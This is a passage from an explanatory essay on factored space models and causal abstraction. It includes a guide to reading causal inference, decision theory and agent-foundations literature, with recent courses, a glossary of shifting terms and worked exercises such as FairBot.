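No causal graph over the energies, the temperature and the reading can represent all three. Under d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph, any graph that represents the first two implies that the third is false. The natural graph, energies → temperature → reading, leaves out the second.

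In a factored space model, the factors are the two energies and the noise, and every other variable is a function of them. The temperature's history consists of both energies, and the reading's history consists of both energies and the noise. Once we know the energies, the temperature is fixed and its history is empty, so it shares no factors with the reading's history, and the two variables are independent. Once we know the temperature, the reading varies only with the noise, while the energies still vary only with each other, so the reading is independent of the energies. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this test works for any variables on the factored space, including functions of other variables.

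The model also orders these variables sensibly in time. Each particle's energy is strictly before the temperature, but the two energies together have the same history as the temperature, so neither the pair nor the temperature comes first. An arrow from the energies to the temperature would wrongly suggest that one event produced another.

Any causal graph whose variables have finitely many values can be turned into a factored space model with the same independences. For each variable, the model has one factor per combination of its parents' values. The smoking lesion problem needs five factors: one for the lesion, and two each for smoking and cancer (with and without the lesion). Since each factor has two values, the factored space has 2⁵ = 32 elements.

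### Separate models for separate levels

Causal abstraction is an older approach, which keeps a separate causal model for each level and specifies how to translate between them. The coarse model is valid only if interventions have matching effects in both. Suppose someone sets the temperature of the gas to 10, either by giving its two particles energies of 10 and 10 or by giving them 8 and 12. If the thermometer responds to the average, the reading has the same probabilities either way, and a model containing only the temperature and the reading is valid. If the thermometer touches only the first particle, the reading will be around 10 in the first case and around 8 in the second. Setting the temperature to 10 then has no definite effect on the reading, so the coarse model is not valid. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this approach needs two models because a causal graph can't properly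 represent both levels at once.

Researchers have used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, and in 2026 Jørgensen and colleagues used it to say when a group counts as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues also had to handle variables that are functions of one another. For example, if one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are logically connected, not causally. If each utility were a node in the graph, nobody could intervene on one without changing the other. The utilities are therefore defined as functions of the variables in the graph and are not nodes themselves.

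### From four outcomes to an agent

Factored sets are still far from describing a realistic agent. Garrabrant's main results require a finite set of outcomes, so a modeller has to round off quantities such as energy. He suspects that the infinite case is important but leaves it for later.

The number of factorisations also grows very quickly. A set of four outcomes has 4, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of sixteen (four bits) has about 182 billion, so checking them one by one is infeasible for anything larger than a toy example. By contrast, a set with a prime number of outcomes has only the trivial factorisation, with a single factor, because the number of outcomes must equal the product of the numbers of values of the factors. The umbrella example with the meteor has this problem because it has five worlds. To model it, one can start with the eight combinations of meteor, weather and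 umbrella, and treat the four that include a meteor as a single world.

Factored sets aren't a decision theory either. Garrabrant lists embedded agency among their possible applications, but the definitions of history, orthogonality and time don't include acts or utilities. In the noisy line example, the definitions can be used to infer that the sent bit comes before the received one, but not whether anyone chose the sent bit. A theory of choice would also have to specify which factors belong to the agent and what would follow if the agent chose differently.

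## What newcomers read, and in what order

Causal inference, philosophical decision theory and agent foundations developed as separate literatures, and most newcomers know only one of them. The standard texts assume different mathematical backgrounds, and several argue for a particular position.

### Texts on causal inference

The easiest introduction to causal models is *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* (2016), by Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell. (Clark Glymour, Meek's co-author on whether choices are interventions, is a different person.) Its four short chapters cover basic probability and regression, causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals, with exercises throughout. A reader needs little more than school algebra. The people who intervene in its examples are mostly doctors and experimenters who are not part of the graph, so the book doesn't prepare readers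 for problems where an agent's own choice has causes.

Pearl's *Causality* (second edition 2009) is the book to consult when the primer states a result without proving it. It assumes fluency in probability, and several of its chapters began as research papers and still read like them. Pearl also argues against statisticians who avoid causal language, or who state causal questions without drawing a graph. The book predates the recent theorems about what adaptable agents must know, but its account of interventions and counterfactuals is still standard.

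### Texts on decision theory

Schwarz's course notes are probably the best place to start on decision theory. Their ninth chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, lists three advantages of evidential decision theory before presenting any case against it, and leaves Newcomb's problem open. It marks the difficulty of its exercises with one to three daggers. The chapter relies on earlier ones for its theory of utility, so a reader who starts there will have to take some derivations on trust.

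The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, revised in 2024, is a good overview of the published debate, but it favours the causal theory. Before introducing Newcomb's problem, it states that an agent "should perform an efficacious act rather than an auspicious act". It then treats the arguments for taking one box as objections to answer. The formulas come quickly, and for the basics of credences the entry refers readers to a 2022 textbook by Michael Titelbaum.

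James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) is a book-length formal treatment, and difficult for anyone unused to proofs. Its main theorem about expected utility yields either CDT or EDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. The book came out eight years before Egan's psychopath button case, so Joyce's replies to that case, which concern deliberation, are in later articles.

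Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) takes the other side, defending EDT and attacking CDT with a series of examples. According to the encyclopedia entry, Ahmed's objections depend on controversial assumptions, including one about sequences of choices. That is a fair criticism, but an evidentialist would say the same of the causal theorist's dominance principle. Ahmed also edited *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection for people who would rather read several authors.

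### Texts on agent foundations

*Embedded Agency*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the usual introduction to agent foundations. Most of it needs no mathematics beyond basic probability, although the five-and-ten problem is hard to follow without some logic. It is a list of open problems rather than a course, and it predates Cartesian frames and factored sets. It is also less neutral than it looks, because it says that updateless decision theory "performs well in Newcomblike problems". This assumes that taking one box is performing well, which a two-boxer would dispute.

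*Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains Newcomb's problem and its relatives from the beginning, but readers should know the do-operator first. It is a work of advocacy, so a newcomer should read Schwarz's review straight afterwards. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* covers similar ground for programmers, with short pieces of code. It is unfinished, with notes such as "put real diagram here" where the graphs should be. It is also more partisan than the paper, and describes EDT's formula as "almost universally agreed to be wrong". Readers of Ahmed or Schwarz's notes will see that there is no such agreement.

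*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, by Soares, gives MIRI's reading list, which starts with set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then has a section for each research topic. Soares tells readers to skip what they know and "not grind away for the sake of grinding away". The decision theory section lists a general textbook by Martin Peterson, some provability logic (the mathematics behind Löb's theorem) and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with a series of blog posts for anyone who finds that paper too fast. The reading list has a heading for probabilistic inference but none for causal inference.

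A notice at the top of the guide says that MIRI has barely updated it since 2015. The guide still says that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty exists, although *Logical Induction* supplied one in 2016. Its list of decision theory papers predates functional decision theory. In 2019 MIRI began sending newcomers to *Embedded Agency* instead, together with a set of exercises by Garrabrant on fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that certain functions return at least one input unchanged. The existence of Nash equilibria follows from one such theorem, and the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem comes from another. By 2022 MIRI's first recommendations were a general field guide to alignment research, an essay on becoming an independent researcher and a set of recorded conversations.

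The guide replaced a longer list. A commenter on the announcement, *MIRI Research Guide*, noticed that the guide had dropped many computer science courses and seemed to have replaced model theory with type theory.

The research agenda behind the guide is now mostly of historical interest. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divide the work into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant designs and the specification of values. Decision theory and logical uncertainty fall under reliable designs. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* notes that the phrase originally covered the whole agenda, which can confuse anyone who reads older and newer texts together.

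In 2023 the causal-incentives researchers, including Everitt and MacDermott, wrote *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, an introductory sequence of forum posts. It starts with Pearl's three levels, moves on to agency and incentives, and assumes very little background. The researchers are explaining their own methods, so the limits of those methods are easier to find in the papers, particularly *Discovering Agents*. The sequence also predates the theorem about robust agents.

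### Courses and fellowships in 2025 and 2026

The recent programmes advertise a lot of learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from how much data. In January 2025, Gergely and Kōshin's *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course* offered six weeks of lectures, four hours a week, for people with the mathematics of an undergraduate major. The topics included sequential decision problems, bandits and sample complexity. They described the course as the first part of a longer path to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism, but it ended well before reaching either.

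Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a full-time course called the Iliad Intensive. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026), released in May, contains the course's exercises, solutions and lecture notes. The notes cover topics such as singular learning theory, which studies how models with redundant parameters learn, and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training data. Iliad selects students mainly for mathematical expertise, usually a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The April and June sessions were in London and lasted a month each. Iliad's *Fall 2026 Programs* announcement described a three-week version in Berkeley in August and a research fellowship in London from September to December. The Intensive introduces technical alignment in general, so it would be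 an indirect way for a philosopher to learn about Newcomb's problem.

The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety, which runs in 2026–27, spends one of its twelve weeks on agency and decision theory, including causal models of incentives. The course lists the Iliad curriculum as suggested reading. General AI safety courses begin with less closely related topics. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an eight-week reading group in spring 2026, starts with machine learning, trends in AI progress and badly specified rewards. It has no work between meetings.

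AFFINE ran a month-long seminar near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with Demski and Wyeth among the announced mentors. It gave its 30 participants a list of topics instead of a fixed syllabus and asked them to learn each one by teaching it to one another. It also dropped the usual requirement for a research project. In their retrospective, *AFFINE*, the organisers judge that the peer teaching worked but the schedule was too full. Next time they would begin more deliberately, with the hard problems and the obvious failures of existing models. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, but the organisers concede they couldn't measure the free, unhurried thinking they were trying to encourage.

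Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, pays people to do research rather than coursework. In 2025 it advertised a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics, open to keen undergraduates and extendable to a year. *Research Fellowship (2026)* again offered ten weeks, with projects on world models that use dynamical systems, probability and information theory. For people further along, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications to a five-day conference for about 35 people in Pittsburgh in March 2026.

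### Words that change their meaning

People who move between these literatures will meet familiar words in unfamiliar senses.

| Word | Causal inference | Philosophical decision theory | Agent foundations and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen | Any claim of the form "if I did A, S would obtain", even about the future | What would follow from an act not taken, an observation not made or a false mathematical statement |
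| Policy | Often a measure applied to a population, such as a smoking ban | Less common; "plan", "strategy" and "disposition" do similar work | A rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation |
| Value | The value a variable takes | For Gibbard and Harper, how welcome the news of an act would be | In reinforcement learning, expected total reward |

The word "counterfactual" causes the most trouble. Arbital calls P(outcome | do(act)) a counterfactual conditional, as philosophers normally would, but Pearl places it on the level of interventions, one below counterfactuals. A statistician who takes the word in Pearl's sense will look in the expression for evidence about what actually happened and find none. MIRI distinguishes "action counterfactuals" from "observation counterfactuals", and uses "counterlogical" for a supposition that contradicts mathematics.

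"Utility" is nearly as confusing. Gibbard and Harper use it for the causal quantity U, whereas *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* follows Jeffrey in using it for an act's evidential expected utility. The sentence "rational agents choose the act with the highest utility" therefore states CDT in one text and EDT in the other.

### Three orders of study

These routes assume that the reader already knows her own field and wants to reach the research papers without reading everything.

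| | Philosopher | Statistician or machine-learning researcher | Logician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schwarz's course notes | The primer | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, first two sections |
| 2 | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry | The causal-incentives sequence | *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* |
| 3 | Ahmed's book | *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* | *Embedded Agency* |
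| 4 | The primer | *Discovering Agents* | *Logical Induction* |
| 5 | *Functional Decision Theory* | *Embedded Agency* | |

**The philosopher** reads Ahmed before Joyce because the encyclopedia entry has already given her the causal side. She needs the primer before *Functional Decision Theory*, whose argument depends on where one cuts a graph. Her exercise extends one in Schwarz's notes. You can go to party A or party B, and you would rather avoid Bob, who wants to be wherever you are. Party A is worth 5 without Bob and 1 with him, and party B is worth 3 without him and 0 with him. There is a 50% chance that Bob finds out where you are going and follows you. Otherwise he picks a party at random, so he ends up at yours 75% of the time:

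EU(A) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

EU(B) = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

EDT and CDT both recommend A, since your choice influences where Bob goes. What does each theory recommend if Bob instead chose his party yesterday, based on a prediction of your choice that is right 75% of the time whichever party you choose?

The figures for EDT stay the same. For CDT, let q be your credence that Bob is at A. Then U(A) = 5 − 4q and U(B) = 3q, so A is better only when q is below 5/7. If you have decided on A, q is 0.75 and B looks better, by 2.25 to 2. If you have decided on B, q is 0.25 and A looks better, by 4 to 0.75, so neither choice is ratifiable. A newcomer who can work this out unaided, from a story that doesn't mention Death or Damascus, is ready for *Embedded Agency*.

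**The statistician or machine-learning researcher** can skim the primer if she already works with causal graphs, but she should read the chapter on decision theory, because machine-learning papers rarely explain why anyone would take both boxes. Her exercise uses numbers from Arbital. Toxoplasmosis is a parasitic infection that, in this story, makes people fonder of cats. It affects 10% of all people and 20% of those who pet a certain cat, which doesn't carry the parasite. Half of all people pet the cat. Being healthy is worth 100, being infected is worth 0, and petting the cat adds 1. What average value would she find in the records for people who pet the cat and for those who don't, and what would a randomised trial show?

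In the records, people who pet the cat average 81 and the others average 100, because all the infected people are in the first group. In a trial, those who pet the cat average 91 and the others average 90. The newcomer should then explain why such a trial would mislead the makers of the fleet of careful cars. If she can, she understands why agent foundations needs more than the do-operator applied to acts.

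**The logician** has the shortest list because she already knows Löb's theorem, the hardest prerequisite. She can leave causal graphs until she wants to read about functional decision theory, but she may need a probability textbook alongside *Logical Induction*. Her exercise comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz and colleagues, which Soares assigns. FairBot is a program that can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof in arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If the proof search has no length limit, what do two copies of FairBot do when they play each other?

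Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although it may look as though each would wait for the other and both would defect. Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". By construction, F is true exactly when it is provable, so arithmetic proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, it also proves F. The same theorem made an agent take the $5, but here it gives both players the better result.

A newcomer should next check that FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. It is much harder to design a program that exploits that opponent, still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and never cooperates with a defector. Barasz and colleagues' solution is PrudentBot.
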